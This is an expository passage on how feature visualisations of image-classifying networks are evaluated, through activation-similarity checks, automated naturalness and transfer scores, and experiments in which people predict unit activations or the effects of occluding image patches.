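Most networks have no such alterations, so Geirhos and colleagues also devised a check for ordinary ones. They argue that if a visualisation of the class "cat" helps explain how a network recognises cats, the network should process it much as it processes a photograph of a cat, and the two should activate similar units in the intermediate layers.

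They applied the check to the class units in the last layer of Inception-V1, using images made with the standard method of Olah and colleagues. For a given layer, they took the activations caused by two images and computed the rank correlation between them, which is high if the same neurons are the most active in both cases. They did this for pairs of photographs from the same class, for pairs from different classes, and for visualisations paired with photographs of the class they were made for. With r for the average correlation of each kind of pair, the scaled similarity is

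s = (r_visualisation − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

A value of 1 means that a visualisation resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble each other, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than photographs of some other class do. For example, if same-class photographs correlated at 0.30, different-class photographs at 0.20, and visualisations with photographs of their own class at 0.21, s would be 0.1.

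The network has 138 layers and sub-layers. Geirhos and colleagues calculated that comparing all photographs of different classes would take about 1,800 years, so they drew ten classes at random, made ten visualisations for each, and compared a sample of the pairs. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.

For about the first two thirds of the layers, s stayed near 0. There, a cat visualisation produced activations about as similar to those of a cat photograph as a pizza photograph would. Similarity rose in the last third, and two other similarity measures showed the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

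The low values in the earliest layers are only weak evidence against the visualisations. Those layers respond to edges and colours, which vary a great deal between photographs of the same class, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualisation might differ from photographs in those layers. The middle layers matter more, because Olah and colleagues described the units in these layers as responding to parts of objects. A cat visualisation that contained the parts the network detects should activate those units.

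A reviewer suggested that the visualisations might fail because they are unlike the training images. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by recomputing the two baselines on two other sets of photographs, one with the ImageNet classes but harder for classifiers, and one with only objects from outside those classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class still resembled each other more than visualisations resembled ImageNet photographs. An ordinary change of dataset therefore does not fully explain the result. But both photographs in each pair came from the same unfamiliar set, whereas visualisations were compared with a different kind of image. Pairing drawings of cats with photographs of cats would be a closer control. If these pairs also scored near 0 in the middle layers, the check would be detecting a difference of style that does not stop people from learning what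 a cat looks like.

The layout of the images may also have lowered the scores. The correlation compares neurons at fixed positions, so it treats an image filled with small cat faces as different from a photograph with one large cat in the centre, even if both contain the same parts. Averaging each channel over the image before computing the correlation would separate differences in content from differences in layout.

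Geirhos and colleagues consider passing the check necessary but not sufficient for a method to be trustworthy. Suppose every training photograph of a cow shows it on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic visualisation of a cow on grass would pass the check but mislead viewers about what the unit responds to. Natural exemplars have the same weakness, and they pass automatically because they are photographs.

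It is less clear that passing the check is always necessary. The main advantage Olah and colleagues claimed for optimisation is that it leaves out whatever merely accompanies the cause. A picture of only grass would best explain the grass unit, but it could score lower than the misleading cow because it would lack everything else in the photographs. A score near 0 through most of the network is harder to excuse for a class unit, which draws on many features. The result covers ten class units in one network and one visualisation method, so we cannot infer from it how hidden units or later methods would score. Geirhos and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new method run the check, and that researchers use visualisations to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them.

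### Scores for naturalness and transfer

Developers need a quicker way to compare methods than experiments with people. When Fel and colleagues introduced MACO, they proposed three automated scores and also reported an experiment in which people predicted activations. All three scores require a known class, so they apply only to units in the last layer.

What they call the plausibility score involves no viewers. It is the distance between a visualisation and the nearest photographs of its class, measured in the activations of the network's intermediate layers, so a lower score is better. FID compares whole sets of images rather than single ones. A separate network, Inception v3, turns every image into a list of numbers, and the score depends on the means μ and covariances Σ of these lists for the visualisations (1) and the photographs (2):

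FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

It is 0 if the two sets have the same means and covariances. The transferability score is the share of visualisations that other classifiers assign to the intended class.

MACO scored better than the standard method on all three measures for all three networks that Fel and colleagues tested. The margin was sometimes small on FID (313 against 318 for a ResNet) but large on transferability. Six other classifiers recognised between 82% and 97% of the MACO images made for the ResNet, but only 20% to 64% of those made with the standard method.

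Images that resemble photographs do better on the first two scores, and MACO builds in some of this resemblance by copying the average Fourier magnitudes of natural images. Fel and colleagues excluded methods based on generative models from the comparison because such methods would inevitably score better for naturalness. This was fair to the other methods, but it also shows the limits of the scores, since a program that ignored the network and returned an ordinary photograph of the class would do extremely well on all three.

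Transferability is higher for images that show features classifiers share. If a network has learnt a shortcut that other classifiers have not, they will probably fail to recognise an image that reveals it. The image will then score badly, even though it shows what an auditor needs to see. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that showing spurious features could lower the scores.

They also found that removing the random crops and added noise from their method raised the images' class score in the network from about 5 to 11.7, but worsened FID from 208 to 325. We would expect this trade-off from the inequality for a(x) − λR(x), and it makes comparisons of naturalness hard to interpret if the images activate the unit to different degrees.

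### When the scores disagree

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, match the activations of real photographs instead of maximising an activation. To visualise a class, their method records the activations of each channel in several layers for 50 photographs and sorts them by size. It then adjusts the new image until its own sorted values match the average of the photographs. This discourages repeating a pattern many times, which would produce too many high values. For a hidden unit, the 50 reference images are the patches of photographs that activate the unit most, and an additional procedure gives more weight to the activations that contribute to the unit.

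They compared methods on ImageNet classes by three scores. One is whether the network recognises its own visualisations, another is FID, and the third is whether CLIP recognises them. CLIP is a separate model trained to match images with captions, and here it had to choose the class whose descriptions fitted the image best. For ResNet-50, the results were:

| Images | Recognised by ResNet-50 | FID (lower is better) | Recognised by CLIP |
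|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 21.3% | 422 | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 361 | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion, in batches of 64 | 100% | 36 | 29.9% |
| DeepInversion, one image at a time | 100% | 124 | 4.7% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 59 | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | – | – | 69.1% |

DeepInversion, an earlier method, optimises the score of a class while matching statistics of the network's activations. ResNet-50 recognised all its images, but CLIP recognised fewer than one in twenty of those produced one at a time. Recognition by the network under study is therefore weak evidence that anyone else could recognise the image. DeepInversion ranks first by FID when it produces images in batches, but VITAL is far ahead by CLIP, so a developer could support either method by choosing the score.

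FID scores depend on which network's activations are compared. For visualisations of a ConvNeXt network, MACO scored better than the standard method (370 against 454) when the activations came from ResNet-50, but slightly worse (63 against 60) when they came from the ConvNeXt. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that FID is aligned with their objective, since VITAL already matches activations to those of real images. The CLIP result is better evidence because CLIP was not used to make the images.

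Small differences in set-up also affect the scores. Fel and colleagues reported that other classifiers recognised more than 80% of their MACO images for a ResNet, but when Görgün and colleagues tested MACO images made for ResNet-50, ResNet-50 itself recognised only 29%. The two teams used different versions of the network and different settings. When Görgün and colleagues raised the resolution from 224 to 1,024 pixels, they found the images easier to read, but all the scores got worse, including FID and CLIP recognition, and ResNet-50 recognised only 2% of the images.

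Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted such proxies only if experiments with people had validated them. There is a little evidence of this for CLIP. Görgün and colleagues asked 58 participants to name what they saw in class visualisations without telling them the class, and the names given to VITAL images were closest to the right answer, so CLIP and people agreed on the best method. But naming the class shows that an image is recognisable, which for a last-layer unit only confirms what we already knew from the label.

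Hidden units have no label, so Görgün and colleagues compared the activations caused by visualisations with those caused by photographs. For 90 units of ResNet-50, they used the 50 most activating photographs as the control set. They computed the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen visualisation activates the unit more than a randomly chosen control photograph does. The AUC was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for the standard method and 0.26 for MACO. The last two methods are supposed to maximise activation, yet the photograph activated the unit more in most pairs. Borowski and colleagues had found that synthetic images activated units in GoogLeNet about ten times as strongly as natural exemplars did, so the optimisation may have worked badly on this network with these settings. The AUC is useful for catching such failures, but it measures only how strongly an image activates the unit,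 so an image of unreadable speckle could get a perfect score.

VITAL's imitation of natural exemplars gives it an advantage, but it can also reproduce their misleading correlations and limit the visualisations to what the dataset contains. The weighting by contribution should reduce these correlations, but it cannot add anything the dataset lacks.

### Comparing images at equal activation

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, dealt with the trade-off between activation and naturalness by holding activation roughly constant. Their starting point is that a regulariser amounts to a hidden assumption about which images are likely. The image that maximises a(x) − λR(x) is the most probable image under the distribution

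π(x) ∝ exp(a(x)) · exp(−λR(x))

The second factor plays the part of a prior, a belief about images held before looking at the unit, and the finished picture mixes this belief with the unit's behaviour. The most probable image may also be quite unlike a typical one, as with the grey square for a unit that detects noise. Zhou and colleagues therefore replace the regulariser with a diffusion model of natural images, p(x), and draw samples instead of searching for a maximum:

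q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(βa(x))

The constant β sets how strongly the unit influences the result. This distribution is the closest to the distribution of natural images among all those with the same average activation, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions. The EnergyDPS program approximates this distribution by nudging the diffusion model towards higher activation at each denoising step.

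They tested it on features of DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, and tuned every method to reach about the activation of each feature's four most activating photographs. They then compared the images by two measures of picture quality, QualiCLIP and NRQM. The other contestants were MACO and DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that makes a diffusion model produce activating images. The averages for 100 randomly chosen features were:

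| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Rating by four people (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 4.5 | 1.92 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 6.7 | 1.95 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 0.58 | 6.8 | 2.92 |

The people in the last column did not know which method had made the images, and rated how clearly each set of four showed a common concept. EnergyDPS came first on every measure, though on NRQM it barely beat DiffExplainer. (The paper's text describes EnergyDPS's NRQM result as comparable to MACO's and higher than DiffExplainer's, which does not fit these figures.) MACO did better than DiffExplainer on QualiCLIP but worse on NRQM, and the human raters scored the two practically the same.

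Matching activation is an improvement because a method can no longer score well with attractive images that hardly activate the feature. But QualiCLIP and NRQM judge only the image, not its relation to the network, so a sharp picture of the wrong object scores as well as one of the right object. EnergyDPS also gets its realism from a generative model, so Olah and colleagues' doubt about where the content of such images comes from applies here too. Zhou and colleagues distinguish interpretability from realism, and warn that preferring natural images may hide evidence that matters to the network but looks unnatural.

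In one demonstration, Zhou and colleagues generated four images for the same feature while pulling them increasingly strongly towards a fixed text description. The content changed markedly, but the activations all stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. They present this as a warning against mixing an outside goal into the objective. The warning applies equally to a regulariser or a generative model, either of which can change what the picture shows without changing the activation.

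## Experiments in which people predict which image activates a unit

If pictures with quite different content can activate a unit equally strongly, activation alone cannot show which are informative. Borowski and colleagues measured how informative pictures are with a forced-choice task, in which people predict which of two photographs activates a unit. Earlier experiments with people had dealt with explanations of a network's final decisions. As far as Borowski and colleagues knew, their experiment was the first to measure how well people can predict activations in the middle of a network.

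### How a trial works

The units were channels of GoogLeNet (Inception V1). Borowski and colleagues averaged each channel's values over the image before the network set negative values to zero, so a photograph could give a unit a strongly negative activation as well as a strongly positive one.

A participant sees 18 reference images for one unit. The nine on the right activate it strongly, and the nine on the left activate it as little as possible. In the synthetic condition, all 18 are feature visualisations made with the standard method of Olah and colleagues. The optimisation raises the unit's activation for the images on the right and lowers it for those on the left. In the natural condition, all 18 come from the top and bottom of a set of 50,000 ImageNet photographs ranked by activation.

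In both conditions, two more photographs, the query images, appear in the middle of the screen. One comes from near the top of the ranking and the other from the bottom. The participant picks the one that should activate the unit strongly by clicking a confidence rating beside it, from 1 (not confident) to 3 (very confident). There is no time limit, but the program records how long the answer took. It then marks the correct image.

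For the easiest units, the two sides showed clearly different things, such as dogs and humans, or food and cats. For another unit, both sides showed eyes, with earthy colours on the right and limb-like structures on the left. One participant had to match a photograph of a frog, which resembles both sides. The task requires no knowledge of neural networks. Participants without a technical background were told that a computer program had favourite images and that they should find another one. On their project page, Borowski and colleagues describe the task as deciding which central image is more similar to those on the right.

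The experiment was designed to find the best performance that people can reach with these images. The strongly activating query image always ranked between 91st and 110th of the 50,000 photographs, and the other was among the 20 lowest. Participants practised first, received feedback after every trial, and saw nine images per side because people in pilot tests had preferred nine to four. They worked in a darkened room with their heads on a chin rest. To check their attention, occasional trials had an obvious answer because one query image was a copy of a reference image. Participants missed only 2 of 180 such trials in the first experiment. A poor score under such favourable conditions would have been strong evidence against feature visualisation, but a good score shows only that the images can help when the two photographs lie at opposite extremes for the unit.

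### Accuracy, speed and expertise

Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in the first experiment. Each completed 45 trials in each of three conditions: synthetic reference images, natural reference images, or no references. The second experiment had 23 participants, ten experts and 13 non-experts, and used 80 units, 20 of them from the first experiment. It varied the number of reference images and whether they included low-activation images, with 20 trials for each combination.

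A percentage of correct answers is easier to interpret after a correction for guessing. Suppose a participant knows the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest. With two options, the expected share of correct answers is

p = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2p − 1

This treats knowledge as all or nothing, which is a simplification, but it gives a sense of how much the images contributed.

| Reference images | Correct, synthetic | Correct, natural | k, synthetic | k, natural |
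|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine high and nine low (first experiment) | 82% ± 4 | 92% ± 2 | 64% | 84% |
| Nine high and nine low (second experiment) | 72% ± 4 | 91% ± 3 | 44% | 82% |
| One high only (second experiment) | 64% ± 5 | 73% ± 4 | 28% | 46% |

The ± figures are two standard errors, roughly a 95% range for the average participant. (For a single synthetic image, the paper's abstract gives 65%.)

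Without reference images, participants scored close to 50%, so they could rarely tell the answer from the query images alone. Feature visualisations therefore helped a lot, but natural exemplars, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline, helped more. Participants made more than twice as many mistakes with feature visualisations as with natural exemplars in the first experiment, and about three times as many in the second. When they answered correctly, they were also 3.7 seconds faster on average with natural exemplars, so they did not do better with them only because they studied them for longer. Natural exemplars also helped more in most layers of the network.

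The second experiment reproduced the natural score almost exactly, but with the same arrangement of images, the synthetic score fell ten points from the 82% that people usually quote from this work. We cannot tell what caused the drop, because three quarters of the units were new, most participants were not experts, and participants had fewer trials per arrangement to learn from feedback.

Expertise alone is an unlikely cause, because experts and lay participants in the second experiment did not differ significantly (p = .44), and both groups did better with photographs. Borowski and colleagues had expected experts to do better. They also wondered whether computational neuroscientists, who often know similar optimised images from research on monkeys and rodents, would outperform computer vision specialists, but the two groups scored about the same. With groups this small, the experiment could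 have missed a modest advantage. Still, the result suggested that later experiments could use many paid participants recruited online.

Participants did worst when they saw one optimised image per unit, which is what publications often show. Adding the other 17 images raised the score by 18 points for photographs but by only 8 for feature visualisations. This may be because nine photographs differ in almost everything except what activates the unit, so comparing them narrows down the answer. Several optimised images for one unit, however, may share the same misleading details. Participants also said that the low-activation images influenced their decisions, because they could sometimes identify the weakly activating photograph and choose the other one.

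Results differed greatly between some units. For one unit, four of the ten participants in the first experiment were right with synthetic references and nine with natural ones. For another, nine were right with synthetic references and four with natural ones. Ten answers per unit is a small sample, but someone with a 92% chance of success on each trial would get four or fewer out of ten right less than once in 10,000 attempts. The second unit was therefore almost certainly harder than average to interpret from photographs, and its feature visualisations may have shown something that the photographs did not. Olah and colleagues had suggested that the two kinds of image might work best together. Borowski and colleagues did not test the combination, but recommended it for future experiments.

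Borowski and colleagues inspected the trials themselves, but this did not explain the results very well. Difficult units tended to have varied reference images, or features that matched no familiar concept. To their surprise, horizontal and vertical stripes in one early layer were clear in the photographs but unclear in the optimised images. They were also often surprised that participants had picked the correct photograph, and they don't know how the participants did it.

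### The dispute over natural query images

Natural exemplars may have an unfair advantage in this task, since the query images are also photographs with extreme activations. Borowski and colleagues raise this objection but reply that natural inputs are the right test, because explanations are mainly meant to help us understand how units behave on them. They add that supporters of feature visualisation present its independence from natural images as a strength, because it supposedly shows more precisely what a unit is sensitive to. If so, the benefit should have appeared when participants used the images to predict responses to photographs, and it did not.

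This is a good reply for anyone deciding which images to look at before predicting a unit's response to a photograph, but it is less convincing as evidence about what participants learnt. The strongly activating query image came just below the reference photographs in the same ranking, so it was practically another exemplar. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. Its exemplars would probably show whole birds, and so would the query image, so a participant who wrongly concluded that the unit responds to beaks would still usually choose correctly.

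The experiment shows that people can predict which image activates a unit without separating the causes of activation from things that merely accompany them, when the two occur together in the query images. It therefore does not refute the claim by Olah and colleagues that optimisation separates them. Testing that claim would require query images that contain one without the other, such as a feather lying on a table.

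The reply also depends on the purpose of the explanation. An auditor may want to predict how a unit will react to inputs unlike any in the dataset, such as cartoons, images from a faulty camera, or pictures that an attacker has altered. The auditor is then no longer trying to explain behaviour on ordinary photographs, so the gap between 82% and 92% is no help in choosing reference images.

Natural exemplars may not be enough to show how a unit would respond to an attacker's image. The optimised image that Bladon and Bent made for a face-responsive brain area produced a far higher predicted response than a photograph of a face did, so a model can have strong responses that no collection of photographs would reveal. Feature visualisations would not necessarily be better, because each one shows only a single place outside the range of photographs that the optimiser happened to reach, and an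 attacker's image may lie elsewhere.

A fair test would combine both kinds of reference image with several kinds of query image. If feature visualisations helped more only when the query images were also optimised, participants might just be matching the style of the images, which is the original objection in reverse. An advantage on drawings or damaged images would be much better evidence, since neither kind of reference image closely resembles them. The experiments of Borowski and colleagues and of Zimmermann and colleagues used only photographs as query images, so they don't settle the question.

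### A comparison of nine networks

Researchers had developed feature visualisation largely on GoogLeNet, and the results might have been different for newer networks. Larger networks have more units to share their features among, which could reduce superposition and make each unit easier to understand. Networks trained on more data also make decisions more like those of people, perhaps because they rely on features that people use too. Zimmermann and colleagues tested these ideas by repeating the experiment on nine networks, chosen to allow four comparisons:

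| What differs | Networks |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | From GoogLeNet (6.8 million) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million) |
| Design | GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50 and DenseNet-201; ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B |
| Training data | ResNet-50 and ViT-B, each trained on about 1 million ImageNet photographs or, in a CLIP version, on 400 million images |
| Resistance to adversarial examples | ResNet-50, with and without training against them |

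They randomly chose 84 units from each network and recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant answered 40 real trials, and they kept recruiting until 63 people had passed the quality checks for each network and type of reference image, which gave 30 answers per unit. Including harder versions of the task, they collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all the checks. They rejected the others mostly because participants had failed practice or attention trials, answered implausibly fast or slowly, or nearly always chosen the image in the same position. The scores therefore come from attentive people who had shown that they understood the task.

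The settings used to generate synthetic images for GoogLeNet did not suit other networks, and sometimes two units in the same layer needed different settings. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore used a program to adjust the settings for every unit. The program gave as much weight as possible to differences between the optimised images while keeping their activations at least as high as those of the most activating photographs. This made the images comparable across networks without anyone tuning them by eye. The method produced no coherent images for the two vision transformers. An existing alternative produced coherent images, but only by adding so much noise that it amounted to a random search, so Zimmermann and colleagues tested the transformers with photographs only.

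In all seven networks with both conditions, participants did worse with feature visualisations than with natural exemplars, so the original finding was evidently not peculiar to GoogLeNet. Participants scored significantly higher with feature visualisations from a ResNet-50 trained against adversarial examples than with those from the ordinary ResNet-50 or any other network except GoogLeNet. Gradient ascent has fewer ways to raise the activation with meaningless speckle in an adversarially trained network, so this result suggests that part of the weakness of feature visualisation comes from the search for the image. Even for this network, natural exemplars were far more helpful.

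Scale made little difference to participants' scores. With natural exemplars, they scored about 80% for every network, and most of the differences between networks were not significant. They scored slightly lower for ConvNeXt and the vision transformers than for GoogLeNet. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but more accurate networks were no easier to interpret from natural exemplars, and seemed harder to interpret from feature visualisations. Networks whose decisions resembled those of people were no easier to interpret either.

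Zimmermann and colleagues designed the experiment to detect differences of ten percentage points, the smallest they considered relevant in practice, so it cannot exclude smaller effects. GoogLeNet's position near the top is also less certain because its units all came from the final layers of its building blocks, as in earlier work, whereas units in the other networks came from a wider range of layers. Small differences are also hard to interpret because the baseline measured in the control experiment by Colin and colleagues varied between networks. However, the main result does not depend on an exact ranking. If scale had made units much easier to understand, a network with 13 times as many parameters as GoogLeNet should have done clearly better. In a later automated analysis of 835 vision models, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* reports that units tend to be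 less interpretable in models that classify more accurately.

Larger training sets seemed to change where the interpretable units are. In the CLIP versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-B, units in later layers were easier to predict than units in early ones. The rank correlations between depth and score were 0.39 and 0.64, compared with 0.16 and 0.26 for the same architectures trained on ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that large datasets may make later layers easier to interpret and early ones harder, which would leave the average unchanged. The CLIP versions also learn from captions instead of class labels, so the amount of data may not be the only cause.

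Scores varied much more between units than between networks. Zimmermann and colleagues tried to predict which units people would find easy from how concentrated the activation was in one part of the image and from how rarely the unit was active, but neither measure worked. A unit's score with photographs also poorly predicted its score with feature visualisations. The two were moderately correlated in a few networks, with no general pattern. Photographs and feature visualisations may therefore suit different units, as the two contrasting units in the first experiment of Borowski and colleagues had suggested.

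Confident answers were more often correct than less confident ones in almost all the networks when people used natural exemplars, but in two networks at most when they used feature visualisations. People who used the synthetic images made more mistakes and had little sense of when they were making them, which is a serious drawback for anyone who inspects a unit without access to the right answer.

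### Less extreme query images

All of these scores come from photographs at the extremes of a unit's activation range. In the comparison of nine networks, fewer than 200 of the roughly 1.2 million training photographs activated the unit more than the strongly activating query image did. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment for ResNet-50 and its CLIP version with query images from around the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, and from the corresponding points at the low end. They kept the reference images as extreme as before.

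About 12,000 photographs activate the unit more strongly than an image at the 99th percentile. With natural exemplars, accuracy fell steeply when the test images moved from the extremes to this percentile, and it continued to fall at the 95th and 85th. With feature visualisations, a similarly small change brought accuracy close to chance. Those scores had been fairly low to begin with, so Zimmermann and colleagues did not try more difficult versions. Geirhos and colleagues had proved only that a unit's extremes need not determine its behaviour elsewhere. In this experiment, people could barely use the synthetic extremes to predict which of two photographs activated the unit more, even though both activations were still far from typical.

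Good performance on the easy task was also a poor guide to which units would remain understandable. Nearly all units became harder to predict, but the size of the drop was not strongly related to the original score. (By mistake, only 63 of the 80 units in this part of the study were the same at every level of difficulty. An analysis restricted to those 63 showed the same rapid decline.)

The harder task would be unfair if less extreme photographs activated a unit for a different reason than the reference images did. Participants who saw only cat faces as references, for example, could not be expected to infer that the unit also responds to car bodies. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that the harder query images should reflect the same behaviour as the reference images, because the distribution of activations is a single smooth hump with no separate peaks at the ends. This argument is weaker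 than it seems, because a single hump does not imply a single cause. If cat faces produce activations between 4 and 10 and car bodies produce activations between 2 and 8, the two groups overlap, and their combined distribution can be smooth. The paper also shows the hump for 15 units of GoogLeNet, although the harder trials used units from two other networks.

If a unit responds to several things, the failure would still leave users with a mistaken idea of what activates it, but the remedy would be different. Reference photographs from around the 95th percentile might let participants predict which other photographs activate the unit to a similar degree. In that case the unit would be understandable, and the most activating images would be the wrong ones to show. Photographs at that level are easy to obtain from the ranking. Activation maximisation has no obvious equivalent, since the images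 that Borowski and colleagues obtained by stopping the optimisation early hardly resembled anything.

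## Experiments in which people predict the effect of hiding part of an image

Less extreme query images make the image-choice task harder, but they still contain features that tend to occur together in photographs. Almost every photograph of a dog's face includes the eyes, so someone who thinks that a unit responds to faces when it responds only to eyes will usually still choose correctly between whole photographs.

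An experimenter can expose this mistake by changing only one of the two features. If hiding the eyes sharply reduces the unit's activation but hiding the muzzle barely changes it, the unit depends on the eyes. Hiding the eyes would also distinguish between units f and g in the discussion of theory, which share a visualisation but weight fur and eyes differently.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this idea experimentally. They reasoned that anyone who understands what causes a unit's activation should be able to predict how a deliberate change to the input will affect it. If optimisation separates causes from things that merely accompany them, people who have seen feature visualisations should predict such effects better than people who have seen natural exemplars. Doshi-Velez and Kim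 had proposed a more open task, in which a person says what would have to change in an input to produce a different output. Zimmermann and colleagues instead offered a choice between two changes, which made it practical to run thousands of trials.

### One photograph, two patches

The 18 units, two from each of nine layers of GoogLeNet, came from the first experiment of Borowski and colleagues. Each trial began with one of the 20 photographs, out of about 600,000, that activated the unit most. A program covered part of the photograph with a patch of 90 by 90 pixels, filled with the average colour of the pixels underneath, and compared the unit's activation for all possible positions of the patch. It kept two copies of the photograph, the one with the lowest activation and the one with the highest.

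The participant saw the original photograph, the two copies and usually nine reference images, and had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. In the example from the instructions, the reference images contain bird-like structures and the photograph shows a bird and a dog on the water. One copy hides the bird and the other hides the dog, so the right answer is the copy that still shows the bird. The references did not include images that activate the unit least. Colin and colleagues suspected that people used such images to eliminate the wrong answer in the image-choice task.

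Zimmermann and colleagues compared five conditions, in which participants saw feature visualisations made with the standard method, natural exemplars, a mixture of five exemplars and four visualisations, partly blurred exemplars, or no references. The mixture follows the common practice of looking at both kinds of image together. In the blurred condition, only the patch that most affected the unit stayed sharp, so participants could see where in each photograph to look.

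Fifty workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk took part in each condition, and nobody took part in more than one, so other researchers can add a new kind of visualisation later without repeating the rest of the experiment. Each worker answered one trial for each of the 18 units and three extra trials with obvious answers. There were ten sets of photographs, and five workers per condition saw each set.

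Zimmermann and colleagues fixed five rules for excluding people before they collected the data. Workers had to:

- get a whole block of four practice trials right, in at most five attempts;
- answer at least two of the three obvious trials correctly;
- choose each side at least once;
- spend at least 20 seconds on the instructions;
- finish the experiment in no less than 90 seconds and no more than 15 minutes.

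People without references had looser time limits. They also did not have to pass the practice trials, because those trials had no clear right answer without references.

Before relying on online workers, the team repeated the image-choice experiment with 130 workers per condition, using units from one branch of the network. The workers scored 84% with natural exemplars and 65% with feature visualisations, replicating the earlier laboratory finding.

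### Almost the same score with every kind of reference

In Zimmermann and colleagues' study, the two first authors also answered every trial, as a comparison with people who certainly understood the task. The ± figures below are two standard errors.

| Reference images | Online workers | Two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisations | 67% ± 4 | 69% ± 5 |
| Natural exemplars | 67% ± 3 | 73% ± 3 |
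| Mixture of both | 67% ± 3 | 68% ± 4 |
| Partly blurred exemplars | 66% ± 3 | 70% ± 4 |
| None | 60% ± 3 | 62% ± 3 |

(The paper's abstract gives 68% for feature visualisations, a point more than its text.)

Among the workers, only the condition without references differed significantly from the others. The reference images helped, but it made almost no difference which kind people saw. The margins of error allow a gap of about five points between feature visualisations and natural exemplars in either direction. The causal argument for optimisation would lead us to expect a large advantage for feature visualisations, which the experiment would have detected.

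Natural exemplars also lost the 19-point advantage they had in the online image-choice experiment, which used half of the same units and recruited workers from the same website. This supports the objection that the image-choice task favours photographs because the query image is practically another exemplar.

The mixture, which Borowski and colleagues had recommended testing, did not improve people's predictions, although participants saw nine images in total rather than nine of each kind. The partly blurred exemplars did not help either, and people took longest with them, about nine seconds per trial. Evidently, showing people the important region of a photograph was not enough for them to work out what the unit responded to there.

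The experts scored only one to six points higher than the workers, so carelessness does not explain the low scores. The experts' scores are an imperfect upper limit, because the experts saw the same photographs again in each condition and had already labelled the main objects in them. Workers also spent longer on trials with references (six to nine seconds) than on trials without (about four), which suggests that they looked at the references.

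### What simple rules achieve

People who had seen no references still scored 60%, so the photographs themselves must contain clues. A photograph that strongly activates a unit usually shows something the unit responds to, and that is often the main object. Zimmermann and colleagues tested how far four rules would get without any information about the unit:

| Choose the copy in which the patch… | Correct |
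|---|---|
| is farther from the centre | 49% |
| hides less of the main object | 63% |
| covers the more uniform area | 63% |
| covers the area that people are less likely to look at | 61% |

For the second rule, three of the researchers judged by eye which patch hid more of the main object. In 58 of the 180 trials, the object was unclear or the three disagreed without much confidence, so the analysis used random choices instead of their judgements. For the last rule, the predictions came from a computer model of human attention.

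The two best rules score within four points of people who had studied nine feature visualisations. Those people scored 67%, which corresponds to knowing the answer in 34% of trials under the correction for guessing used for the image-choice task, k = 2p − 1. The corrected score is 26% for the best rules and 20% for people without references. Most of what participants achieved with feature visualisations was therefore possible without them.

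Whether the benefit is seven points or four depends on the question. The seven-point gain over people without references measures how much the images changed people's answers. For someone who wants to know whether the images are worth making, the better comparison is with the best free alternative. That leaves four points, which is no larger than the margin of error. Even this may flatter the images. When Zimmermann and colleagues took the majority vote of the three researchers who applied the main-object rule, it was right in 70% of trials, more often than the average worker with any kind of reference. (The comparison is slightly unfair, since a majority vote among workers would probably also beat a single worker.)

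A similar score does not prove that people followed these rules, so Zimmermann and colleagues also compared answers trial by trial. They used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of trials on which two deciders agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance, about half in this task. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

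People with natural exemplars agreed with the attention model at κ = 0.40, or on about 70% of trials. If a person who is right 67% of the time and a model that is right 61% of the time made unrelated mistakes, kappa would be only about 0.07. Much of the agreement must therefore come from people and the model favouring the same copies, whether or not those were correct. Agreement with the model was 0.32 for people without references and 0.27 for people with feature visualisations. Participants in every condition seem to have relied partly on what stood out in the photograph.

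Feature visualisations also made people agree less with each other. Kappa between two participants averaged 0.14 with feature visualisations, compared with 0.33 with natural exemplars and 0.28 with no references. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that people draw more consistent information from photographs because they are used to them. Two people who looked at the same feature visualisations often formed different ideas of what the unit responded to, even though their average score was as good as with photographs.

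### Differences between units and photographs

Scores differed widely between units, which the averages don't show. For most units, people scored close to chance or slightly above it, but a few were much easier. One easy unit in a late layer seems to respond to patterns of yellow and black, which are clearly visible in both the references and the query photographs. For one unit in the second of the nine layers, people scored clearly below chance, so something consistently led them to the wrong copy. A unit's scores were usually similar across the five conditions, so the choice of unit mattered more than the choice of reference images. Each unit's score in each condition is based on only 50 answers and could easily be off by ten points or more.

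Part of the difficulty came from the trials themselves. Zimmermann and colleagues measured how much the position of the patch mattered by

d = (a(x_high) − a(x_low)) / a(x)

where x is the original photograph and x_high and x_low are the copies with the higher and lower activation. If the unit responds to something spread over the whole image, such as a texture, both patches remove about the same amount and d is small. The right answer then depends on a slight difference that even a good understanding of the unit might not predict.

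People were more accurate when d was larger. The rank correlation between d and accuracy over all conditions was 0.49 in one of the two network branches that supplied the units, and weaker in the other. In the first branch, it was still 0.43 for people who had seen no references. Trials with a large d were therefore easier even for people who knew nothing about the unit, perhaps because one of the patches covered the main object.

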